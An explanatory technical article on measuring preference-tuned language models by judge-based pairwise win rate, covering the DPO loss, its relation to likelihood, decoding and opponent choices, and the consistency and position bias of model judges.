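# Judging preference-tuned language models by pairwise win rate: how the measurement is made, how reliable it is, and how it relates to likelihood

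## Preference tuning, likelihood and the judge: the basic concepts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and it writes by drawing one piece after another from those probabilities. In preference tuning, a late stage of training, developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, note which answer in each pair is better, and adjust the model's probabilities to favour the better ones. They commonly test whether the tuning worked by computing a win rate. The tuned model and an opponent answer the same set of requests, another model, the judge, compares each pair of answers, and the win rate is the average of its verdicts.

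At any step of training, a developer can also measure the likelihood of the good and bad answers in the dataset, meaning the probability the model gives them. This costs less than measuring win rate because it doesn't require generating text or paying for a judge. Since 2024, researchers have found that likelihood and win rate often do not rise together, although one would expect them to, since a model that gives good answers more probability ought to write more of them. Following a single pair of answers through training and evaluation helps show how this can happen.

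### A preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). For example, if the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a hard yolk?", the chosen response might be "Ten minutes" and the rejected response "Two minutes". A human rater, or a model standing in for one, makes the choice. Datasets hold many thousands of these pairs. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) used a version of the public UltraFeedback dataset with 62,600 pairs for training and 647 for evaluation.

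Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most datasets either use one rater per pair or publish only the aggregated verdict. The labels in these datasets therefore don't distinguish a pair on which four in five people would agree from one on which everyone would.

Before preference tuning, the model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Developers keep a frozen copy of this fine-tuned model, called the reference model, and the training objective compares the model being tuned with it throughout.

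### The likelihood of a response

Language models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that each word in the egg example is one token, and ignore the marker that ends a response. The reference model gives "Ten" a probability of 0.2 as the first token and, once "Ten" is there, gives "minutes" a probability of 0.8. The probability of the whole response is the product, 0.16. For a response of several hundred tokens such a product becomes unmanageably small, so everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

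log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Here π is the model, x the prompt, y the response and y₁, y₂ its tokens. With natural logarithms, "Ten minutes" has a log-likelihood of −1.61 − 0.22 = −1.83. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a per-token average of −0.92. Values closer to zero mean a more probable response.

The sum and the average of the token log-probabilities can rank the same two responses in opposite ways. A ten-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a sum of −1.05 and an average of −0.11. A two-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.7 has a sum of −0.71 and an average of −0.36. The short response is more likely by the sum, and the long one is more likely by the average. This matters in practice because chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open preference-tuned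 model, gave the chosen response the higher likelihood in 42% of pairs by the sum and 54% by the average. Both measures have drawbacks, since the sum penalises length and the average does not correspond to any distribution that we know how to sample text from.

A reader of a training log therefore has to know whether its likelihoods are sums or per-token averages, and whether the training loss uses the same version. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues used sums in two of their three losses and averages in the third, but they reported all likelihoods as per-token averages.

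### From quality to a probability of winning

Preference data records only which response won. The usual way to get from there to a measure of quality is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that also underlies chess ratings. It supposes that each response has a numerical score r, and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

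P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 5 gives 0.99. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. A reward model is a network that learns such scores from preference pairs. Training adjusts it until the sigmoid of the score gap is high for as many of the recorded preferences as possible.

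The assumption that one number per response is enough can fail. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a test case in which the first option beats the second 99% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time, and the third beats the first 75% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences because they form a cycle.

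### The DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the older way to tune a model on preference pairs. Developers first train a reward model, then train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which in theory reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model.

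The derivation is short, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets it out. For a given score function r, the model that best trades score against distance from the reference model π₀ is known exactly:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and it is the same for every response to a prompt. Solving for the score gives

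r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

so a score is, up to a constant, a statement about how far the model has raised a response's probability above its starting value. Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and in that gap Z(x), which nobody could compute, cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair, with y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

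loss = −log σ( β · [ log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

The first log-ratio measures how much more probable the chosen response has become since tuning began, and the second does the same for the rejected response. The sigmoid turns the difference, scaled by β, into the probability that the chosen response wins. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

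In the egg example, suppose the reference model assigns "Ten minutes" a probability of 0.16 and "Two minutes" 0.32, and β is 0.1. Before training, the tuned model equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If training doubles the probability of "Ten minutes" to 0.32 and halves that of "Two minutes" to 0.16, the log-ratios become 0.693 and −0.693, their difference is 1.386, and the loss falls to 0.626. If further training halves both probabilities, to 0.16 and 0.08, the log-ratios become 0 and −1.386. The difference is still 1.386 and the loss is still 0.626, although "Ten minutes" is no more probable than it was before training. The loss depends only on this difference, so the likelihood of chosen responses can fall even while the loss improves.

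A falling loss also doesn't guarantee that the model ranks the pair correctly. Chen and colleagues rewrite the expression in square brackets as the tuned model's own log-ratio, log π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x), plus a constant c that measures how strongly the reference model favoured the rejected response. They prove that the tuned model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one exactly when the loss is at or below −log σ(βc). For the eggs, c is log 2 and the threshold is 0.659, which is easy to reach. If the reference model favoured the rejected response by 50 units of log-likelihood, the threshold would be 0.007. In their training run with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly were ranked correctly by the time the validation loss was lowest. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the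 gap in pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

Two losses related to DPO recur in the experiments. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the sigmoid with a squared error that pulls the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, 1/(2τ), where τ corresponds to β in DPO. The hinge loss, from *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), is zero once the chosen response's log-likelihood exceeds the rejected one's by a set margin. This comparison does not use the reference model.

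Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO because of the thin labels described above. If one response always beats another in a dataset, Bradley–Terry can fit that result only with an infinite score gap, and DPO keeps widening the gap whatever the value of β. In their simplest case, where two responses start equally probable, DPO ends by giving the winner a probability of 1, while IPO with τ = 1 stops at 0.62. However, IPO gives every pair the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this strengthens the training signal on pairs where the true difference in quality is small and weakens it where the difference is large.

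### Fixed responses and the model's own responses

All the quantities so far, from log-likelihoods to losses, are measured on responses already in a dataset. The tuned model did not necessarily write these responses and may never write anything like them. A win rate is measured on responses the tuned model has just written. Researchers call the first kind of measurement off-policy and the second kind on-policy, where "policy" means the model being trained.

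In the egg example, the trained model gives "Ten minutes" a probability of 0.32 and "Two minutes" 0.16. That leaves 0.52 for every other possible answer, from "About twelve minutes" to an irrelevant paragraph, and the likelihoods of the pair don't show how that 0.52 is spread. When answers are several hundred tokens long, the two responses in the dataset are a tiny share of what the model might write. Chen and colleagues argue that a model could learn to classify responses as chosen or rejected very well and still write poorly.

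Shi and colleagues measured both likelihood and win probability. They computed likelihoods on the chosen and rejected responses of a validation set. For the win probability, they had the model answer 433 separate prompts, including code, reasoning and questions with a length limit, and a reward model scored its answers against those of other models. The two measurements therefore used different prompts and text from different sources. The probabilities also differed somewhat, because the researchers generated answers with settings that discard unlikely tokens and make the likelier of the remaining ones even more likely. Any of these differences could cause a gap between likelihood and win probability.

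### Why a model does the judging

Older automatic measures are poor at comparing a model's responses to open-ended requests. Most of them count the words a response shares with a reference answer, so they cannot show when a response is better than the reference. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they tuned a model to summarise Reddit posts. On ROUGE-1, a word-overlap measure, the best tuned version scored slightly below the untuned model, 34.5 against 35.1. Yet a judge preferred its summaries to the human-written references 86% of the time, up from 45% before tuning. Human ratings supported the judge's preference. In a four-way comparison on 100 posts, raters picked the summary from a closely related version as the best 73% of the time.

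Human comparison is the obvious alternative, but it is too slow and expensive for a developer who wants a win rate every few hundred training steps. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made model judges respectable with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 human experts, mostly graduate students. On the first turn, GPT-4, the strongest judge they tested, agreed with the experts in 85% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with one another in 81%.

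That figure excludes ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped, which is one of several biases of model judges. When ties are included and those cases are counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random voting would give 33%. By either measure, GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as often as a second human did, but "over 80%" applies only to comparisons in which both sides chose a clear winner.

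Model judges have since become more common than human evaluation, but they have not replaced most of it. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% used a model as judge before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against humans. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found a weakness in human evaluation too: only about half of the papers they analysed reported the guidelines that raters followed.

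Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4's agreement with humans, again excluding ties, rose from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. Two checkpoints saved a few hundred steps apart in the same preference-tuning run are about as similar as two models can be, so a high average agreement is a poor guide to how well a judge can tell them apart.

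## Computing a win probability over a set of prompts

To compute a win rate, a developer chooses the prompts, the settings for generating text and the opponent, which can be another model or a dataset of ready-made answers. The developer then turns the judge's output on each pair of answers into a number between 0 and 1 and averages those numbers:

W = (1/N) · Σ f(x, y, z)

The sum runs over the N prompts, where x is the prompt, y the tuned model's answer, z the opponent's answer and f the number from the judge. W is the share of prompts on which the tuned model wins if f is always 0 or 1, and its mean win probability if f is a probability. Papers often call both figures a win rate. A mean of 0.6 can come from a model with a 0.6 chance of winning on every prompt, or from one that is certain to win on 60% of prompts and certain to lose on the rest.

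Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, list some properties that a win rate should have. It lies between 0% and 100%, swapping the two models turns W into 100% − W, and a model compared with itself scores 50%. The last property provides a simple test of evaluation code, which should return 50% when the opponent's answers are entered on both sides. This test misses one common bug, in which the code shuffles the order of the answers but doesn't map the judge's labels back to the right model, so every pair scores about 50%. A second run with obviously bad answers on one side reveals the bug.

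### Decoding settings

Temperature and top-p control how the model picks each token. A temperature of T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Values below 1 therefore favour the more likely tokens. Top-p keeps just enough of the most likely tokens for their total probability to reach p, and discards the rest.

Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Shi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.75. The temperature changes the probabilities to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. The two most likely tokens together exceed 0.75, so the model can never write the third. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. That temperature changes the probabilities to 0.571, 0.275 and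 0.154, and the model can write any of the three tokens. A model whose tuning had mostly changed its less likely tokens could look unchanged with the first settings and different with the second.

The maximum response length also matters, because a response that reaches it stops mid-sentence and the judge compares the unfinished text. Shi and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens. Karouzos and colleagues allowed 1,024 for summaries and 128 for answers to questions.

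### The opponent

The meaning of a 50% win rate depends on the opponent. If the opponent is the same model before preference tuning, 50% means the judge found no overall difference, and a lower rate means it found that tuning made the model worse. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) makes this comparison with GPT-4 as judge. There, DPO on human labels gave OPT-13B, an open model, a win rate of 55.7% on Reddit summaries but 43.9% on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness.

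Most models score near one end of the scale when their opponent is much stronger or weaker than they are. Two papers with results for Llama 3 8B show both ends. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han et al., 2026) reports a win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 3.7% for the fine-tuned model before preference tuning and 17.7% after DPO. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compares its models with the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, using DeepSeek-V3 as judge. The fine-tuned model already won 86.5% of the time, and DPO raised this to 87.5%. The prompts, judges and training data also differed, so the opponent doesn't explain the whole contrast, but a model that starts at 86.5% has little room to show improvement.

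When f is a probability from the sigmoid, the measurement is also most sensitive against an opponent of roughly equal strength, because the sigmoid compresses reward differences near 0 and 1. Raising a response's reward by 0.5 lifts its win probability from 0.50 to 0.62 if it started level with the opponent's response. If it started 4 points behind, the same increase lifts it only from 0.018 to 0.029.

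Fixed reference answers don't have to be generated, but their quality can be uneven. Karouzos and colleagues used replies from Reddit as references for questions about engineering and cooking. One user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The reference answer was a one-line remark about letting the fat drip onto potatoes, which does not answer the question, so a win over it is weak evidence of the tuned model's quality.

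### Turning the judge's output into a number

With a yes/no verdict, the judge names the better answer, and f is 1 if that is the tuned model's answer and 0 otherwise. Karouzos and colleagues asked the judge for a single letter, A or B, in their question-answering task. For summaries, they asked it to rank the two texts and return the ranking in a machine-readable format. This method works with any judge that can write text, but it gives a narrow win the same weight as an overwhelming one.

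**Label probabilities.** A language model that is about to write "A" or "B" assigns a probability to each. Suppose it gives "A" 0.72, "B" 0.24 and all other tokens 0.04. Dividing 0.72 by the total for the two labels, 0.96, gives f = 0.75 for the answer labelled A. This method requires a provider that returns token probabilities and a judge that writes the label immediately. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning has usually determined the label, so the probability tends to be close to 0 or 1.

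Dubois and colleagues treat f as an approximation to the human preference. Its accuracy depends on the judge, so a label probability of 0.75 does not by itself mean that three in four people would prefer the answer.

**The sigmoid of a reward difference.** A reward model scores the two responses separately, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap into a probability:

f = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z))

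The sigmoid has the properties that Dubois and colleagues ask for, since swapping the responses turns f into 1 − f and equal scores give 0.5. However, its output depends on the units of the reward. Consider three prompts on which the tuned model's reward differs from the opponent's by +3, −0.2 and −0.2:

| Prompt | Reward gap | Yes/no verdict | Win probability | Win probability with rewards doubled |
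|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.401 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.401 |
| Average | | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The mean win probability is 0.62, although the tuned model's response is better on only one of the three prompts. The large gap on that prompt contributes almost a full win, while the small deficits on the other two each give a win probability only slightly below one half. Doubling every reward doesn't change which response is better on any prompt, but it lowers the mean to 0.60. Multiplying the rewards by six instead lowers it to 0.49, so the tuned model now appears to be behind.

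Changing the reward's units can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose a second model has a gap of +0.4 on all three prompts. It wins every comparison, yet its mean win probability is 0.60, slightly below the first model's 0.62. Doubling the rewards raises the second model's mean to 0.69 and lowers the first's to 0.60.

Training on preference pairs in principle fixes the units of the reward scores, because it uses the sigmoid of the score gap. However, a reward model can still be overconfident or underconfident on new text, and a developer may rescale its output for other purposes. One can check this by collecting human verdicts on pairs where the reward model gives one response a probability of about 0.7, and seeing whether that response wins about 70% of the time. Reporting the share of prompts with a positive gap alongside the mean is simpler. Rescaling the rewards cannot change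 that share, and a large difference between the two figures shows that a minority of prompts with large gaps largely determines the mean.

### Ties and missing verdicts

When two answers are equally good, a label probability or a sigmoid can come out near 0.5, but a yes/no judge has to choose one unless its instructions allow a tie.

If the judge can declare ties, the developer has to decide how to count them. With 80 wins, 60 ties and 60 losses over 200 prompts, counting a tie as half a win gives a win rate of 55%, leaving ties out gives 57%, and counting only outright wins gives 40%. Under the last rule, the opponent's win rate is 30%, so the two rates add up to 70%, and a model compared with itself could score far below 50%. Counting a tie as half a win avoids this problem and keeps every prompt in the average. Nguyen and colleagues appear to have used this rule on MT-Bench, the set of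 80 two-turn questions, since the win rate they report, 73.44% over 160 comparisons, works out to 117.5 wins.

Some judges use a finer scale. A judging prompt printed in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark, offers five labels: either assistant is significantly better, either is slightly better, or the two are about the same. Anyone averaging these labels has to decide how much more a significant win should count than a slight one.

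Karouzos and colleagues gave their judge no tie option, but they let human annotators declare ties when checking it. They then calculated human-judge agreement only on the items that people had not marked as ties. The judge still had to pick a winner on pairs where people saw no difference, and those wins count in the reported win rate. Such forced choices pull the win rate towards 50% if they are effectively random, but bias it if the judge bases them on an irrelevant feature such as length.

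A judge can also fail to return a usable verdict. Nguyen and colleagues compared six models with reference answers on 200 prompts, which should give 1,200 pairs of verdicts from their two judges, but their analysis of agreement covers only 1,180. Losing under 2% hardly matters when the models' win rates are far apart, but it could matter when they are one point apart, particularly if verdicts go missing more often for one model, for example because its answers are longer. Reporting the number of usable verdicts for each model lets readers check for such an imbalance.

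### Four set-ups compared

| Set-up | Prompts | Opponent | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, as Dubois and colleagues describe it | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, label probabilities |
| Shi and colleagues | 433 private prompts | GPT-3.5-Turbo and four other models | Closed reward model, sigmoid of the gap |
| Chen and colleagues | 500 responses to training prompts | Reference model | AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge |
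| Karouzos and colleagues | Reddit posts, news articles and Reddit questions | Reference summaries or chosen responses | GPT-5-nano, yes/no verdicts |

**AlpacaEval** began as a tool for developing Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford, and grew into a public leaderboard. Its creators chose its 805 instructions to represent what users typed into Alpaca's web demo. According to Chen and colleagues, the instructions come from several existing test sets, including HH-RLHF and Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Most are short, with an average length of 165 characters according to *alpaca eval*, part of the documentation for the evaluation toolkit EvalScope. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles long documents or extended conversations.

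Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* records that the first version of AlpacaEval compared models with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Version 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. The judge receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the evaluated model's answer wins. The win rate is the mean of the 805 probabilities. To run the evaluation, a developer supplies a file of instructions and the model's outputs. Tatsu Lab's package page, *alpaca eval*, recommends version 2's default judge configuration. The leaderboard also reports a win rate adjusted for differences in answer length.

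Shi and colleagues write that they used the "LLM-as-a-Judge framework", but their judge was a closed reward model. Elsewhere in the paper, they did use a language model as a judge, with GPT-4o checking answers to factual questions. The term thus covers two different kinds of judge, which affects how to read their main results.

A language model judge reads both responses together, so their order can influence its choice. A reward model scores each response separately, so it can't have this position bias or produce cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A developer can prompt a language model judge to look for particular qualities, such as brevity or accuracy, whereas a reward model usually applies the criteria it learned from its training data.

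Evidence about one kind of judge does not automatically apply to the other. GPT-4's agreement with human experts, for instance, doesn't show that a reward model agrees with them. Shi and colleagues support their choice of reward model by noting that it ranked first on RewardBench, a benchmark that counts how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Doubling every score would change the win probabilities but not that count. The ranking is therefore stronger evidence that the reward model prefers the better response than that its exact probabilities are right.

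A good reason to use a reward model is that it requires fewer evaluations than a language model judge. At a batch size of 32, one pass through the 62,600 training pairs takes about 1,950 steps. Shi and colleagues monitored training every 50 steps, or at 39 checkpoints. Comparing each checkpoint with five opponents on 433 prompts would require about 84,000 comparisons per run from a language model judge. A reward model scores each response once, and the opponents' scores can be reused, so it requires only about 19,000 scores. They trained with six settings for each of three losses, so the saving applies to all 18 combinations.

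The main opponent was GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the others were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. Outsiders cannot reproduce the figures because the 433 prompts and the reward model are private, but they can test whether the same pattern appears elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues followed a Pythia 2.8B model through DPO training on HH-RLHF and compared its responses with those of the reference model. They used prompts from the training data and repeated the measurement on test data. The two models are identical at the first step, so the win rate should start at about 50%. Later win rates measure how much better or worse the tuned model has become in the judge's view.

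Training prompts are a poor test of how a model handles new requests, but they suit this study because it compares the win rate with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher likelihood. Both are measured on the same dataset, so a difference between them can't be due to different data, which could still explain a difference in the study by Shi and colleagues.

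Chen and colleagues identify their judge as AlpacaEval's GPT-4 annotator. The AlpacaEval package includes both a GPT-4 template for ranking responses and the version 2 judge, which outputs a probability, so readers cannot tell from the name which kind of number Chen and colleagues averaged.

Karouzos and colleagues studied how models tuned on one kind of text handle another. Their models learned from preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and then summarised news articles, or learned from engineering questions and then answered cooking questions. Summaries were compared with the reference summary and judged on precise, concise coverage of the main points, while answers were compared with the chosen response and judged on helpfulness. A 60% win rate on summaries therefore does not represent the same level of quality as a 60% win rate on questions. Comparing two tuned models on the same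 task is safer, since the references and instructions stay fixed.

### Judges, prompts and opponents in use in 2026

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions remain a standard prompt set. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes them alongside MT-Bench and Arena-Hard v0.1. Arena-Hard v0.1 contains 500 difficult prompts taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous models' answers. A newer version, Arena-Hard-V2, has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the open model Athene-V2-Chat scores 14.3 on the hard prompts and 24.2 on creative writing. A combined score would depend on how many prompts of each kind it included.

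Other researchers test on held-out prompts from preference datasets. Nguyen and colleagues used 200 prompts from HH-RLHF and 200 from a set of Reddit posts with summaries. They had trained on neither dataset, so the comparison tested whether the tuning carried over to new kinds of requests.

The judges vary more than the prompts do. Qu and colleagues used GPT-4 on HH-RLHF. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports AlpacaEval results from both a GPT-4 and a GPT-4 Turbo judge, with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, and compares GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 500 pairs with those of one human. Nguyen and colleagues chose judges with downloadable weights, which anyone can still run after a provider withdraws its models. They used Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 on the preference datasets. For MT-Bench, their main text names Mixtral-8x22B as the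 second judge but their appendix names Mistral-Large, so it is unclear which one they ran.

The same model sometimes has several roles in training and evaluation. In *S-SPPO*, a small preference model called PairRM labels the training pairs, estimates win rates during development and selects the final model. Its estimates partly measure how well training has optimized for PairRM's preferences, so the separate GPT-4 results are more informative. The overlap is greater in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), where GPT-4o is the teacher during training, the judge and one of two opponents.

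That study uses AlpacaEval's prompts but replaces the default judge, and it states that its results are not comparable with the public leaderboard or with other papers' figures. It also points out that AlpacaEval's best-known validation result does not carry over to other setups. Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between the length-adjusted leaderboard and human votes on Chatbot Arena, but they found it using the default judge and opponent. Researchers who change either one have to show again that their win rates track human preferences.

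## Checking that the judge gives consistent verdicts

A developer can test a judge's consistency without human labels by repeating a comparison, swapping the order of the two responses, and changing the opponent. A judge can pass these tests and still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake every time. The tests matter most for language model judges, because a reward model normally gives a response the same score every time, whatever it is compared with.

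### Repeating the same comparison

A language model judge usually writes with some randomness, so it can give different verdicts on the same pair. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this with the flip rate, the share of repeated trials that disagree with the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (trials with the most common verdict) / (all trials)

A judge that prefers the same response in 43 of 50 trials has a flip rate of 14%. An even split between the two responses gives a rate of 50%, and the rate can exceed that if the judge also declares ties.

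Yagubyan used 29 tasks, ranging from coding to role-play, with one pair of answers for each. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small OpenAI models, compared each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on eight tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. Each judge also had eight tasks with a flip rate above 20%, and GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on a reasoning task.

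The sample is small, and the 95% interval for each judge's mean runs from about 8% to about 20%. Yagubyan also deliberately chose closely matched answers from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them one at a time. Many benchmark comparisons are easier to judge, although two checkpoints from the same training run may be just as close.

The 13.6% also combines random variation with the effect of order, because Yagubyan randomised which answer came first in each trial. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of 0% in a fixed order and about 50% in a random one. To separate the two effects, a developer has to repeat each comparison unchanged and then reverse it. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports both measurements for one judge on material from political science studies. Repeating 493 comparisons unchanged gave the same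 winner 98.6% of the time. Reversing the order changed 8.8% of verdicts in one study and 8.5% in another, about six times as many as changed by chance.

Lowering the judge's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most likely token, removes much of the random variation. In Yagubyan's test, it cut the mean flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's computing system, but position bias could also cause them if the order of the responses still varied.

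Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on answers from ten models. Verdicts changed between runs even though the order of the answers was fixed and the temperature was 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 0.13% on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 9.7% on AlpacaEval. One suspected cause is that the provider processes many requests together, which slightly changes how the hardware rounds numbers.

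Ayyagari defines the flip rate as the share of pairs of runs that disagree, so these figures are not directly comparable with Yagubyan's. If nine runs favour one response and the tenth favours the other, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, so Ayyagari's formula gives 20%, while Yagubyan's gives 10%.

Random flips affect a win rate much less than single verdicts, because they partly cancel out. If the judge gives yes/no verdicts and the flips are independent, a mean flip rate of 13.6% adds random error with a standard deviation of at most 3.4 percentage points over 100 prompts, and 1.2 points over 805. In Ayyagari's runs, no model switched between winning and losing against the baseline, but the order of closely matched models could still change. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval, and their order reversed in four of the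 ten runs.

A developer who needs each verdict to be reliable, for example to use it as a training label, can repeat each comparison and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. The majority of three trials matched it about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 trials. Agreement rises slowly because the flips are concentrated on tasks where the votes are nearly even. If every task had the same flip rate, three trials would reach 95%. On the 15 least stable tasks, 15 trials reached only 90%.

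Such a vote recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may still be wrong. For a win rate, the extra judgments are normally better used on new prompts, which also reduces the error from using a limited set of prompts.

**Prompt wording.** Yagubyan also reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, and tested both versions with two judges on ten tasks with 20 trials each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 judge-task pairs. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because when the votes on a task are nearly even, repeating the trials with the same wording could also change the majority. It is still safest to use identical wording for every model in a comparison and to publish it.

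The required output format can also affect how many verdicts are usable. In an early test by Ayyagari, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text verdicts were unreadable, mostly because the judge ran out of space before reaching its verdict. That rate is probably higher than normal, because the test gave the judge unusually little room for reasoning. Requiring the judge to fill in a fixed set of fields kept at least 99.8% of verdicts usable in the main experiment.

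### Swapping the order of the responses

To measure position bias, a developer has the judge compare each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders. Some verdicts will change when the order does, and the judge favours whichever position it chose more often in those cases.

A judge can give nearly the same verdicts every time and still have a strong position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed its verdict in Ayyagari's repeated runs. But *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on pairs from SummEval, a dataset of news summaries, and found 908 pairs on which order affected its verdict. In 794 of them, the judge chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times. Ayyagari's main experiment always placed the baseline's answer first, so a judge with this bias would have favoured all ten models in every run, and repeating the runs would not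 have revealed the bias.

The direction of position bias can depend on the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had judges compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed with the order of the texts, it chose the first text 97% of the time on readability and 3% of the time on essays. A developer has to measure position bias on the task the judge will be used for.

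The evidence on GPT-4o-mini also conflicts. *BayesJudge* finds that it favours the second position, while Yagubyan reports that it favours the first, because "A" won the majority of trials on 21 of 29 tasks. However, Yagubyan uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the result could reflect the model's preference for its own answers.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, concludes that position bias is now negligible. Five judges compared pairs of identical responses, and their rates of choosing the first and the second differed by at most 4 percentage points. This test is lenient because the judges could declare a tie, and identical texts are easy to recognize as equal. It doesn't show whether the judges favor one position when two different responses are similar in quality.

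The order in which a judge sees two texts matters most when the texts are close in quality. In Brocai and Becker's readability test, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, kept its verdict after the texts were swapped on 57% of the pairs that humans rated closest and on 96% of those they rated furthest apart. Low overall consistency is also weak evidence that a judge ranks texts poorly. The smaller Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the human ranking (0.68 and 0.69).

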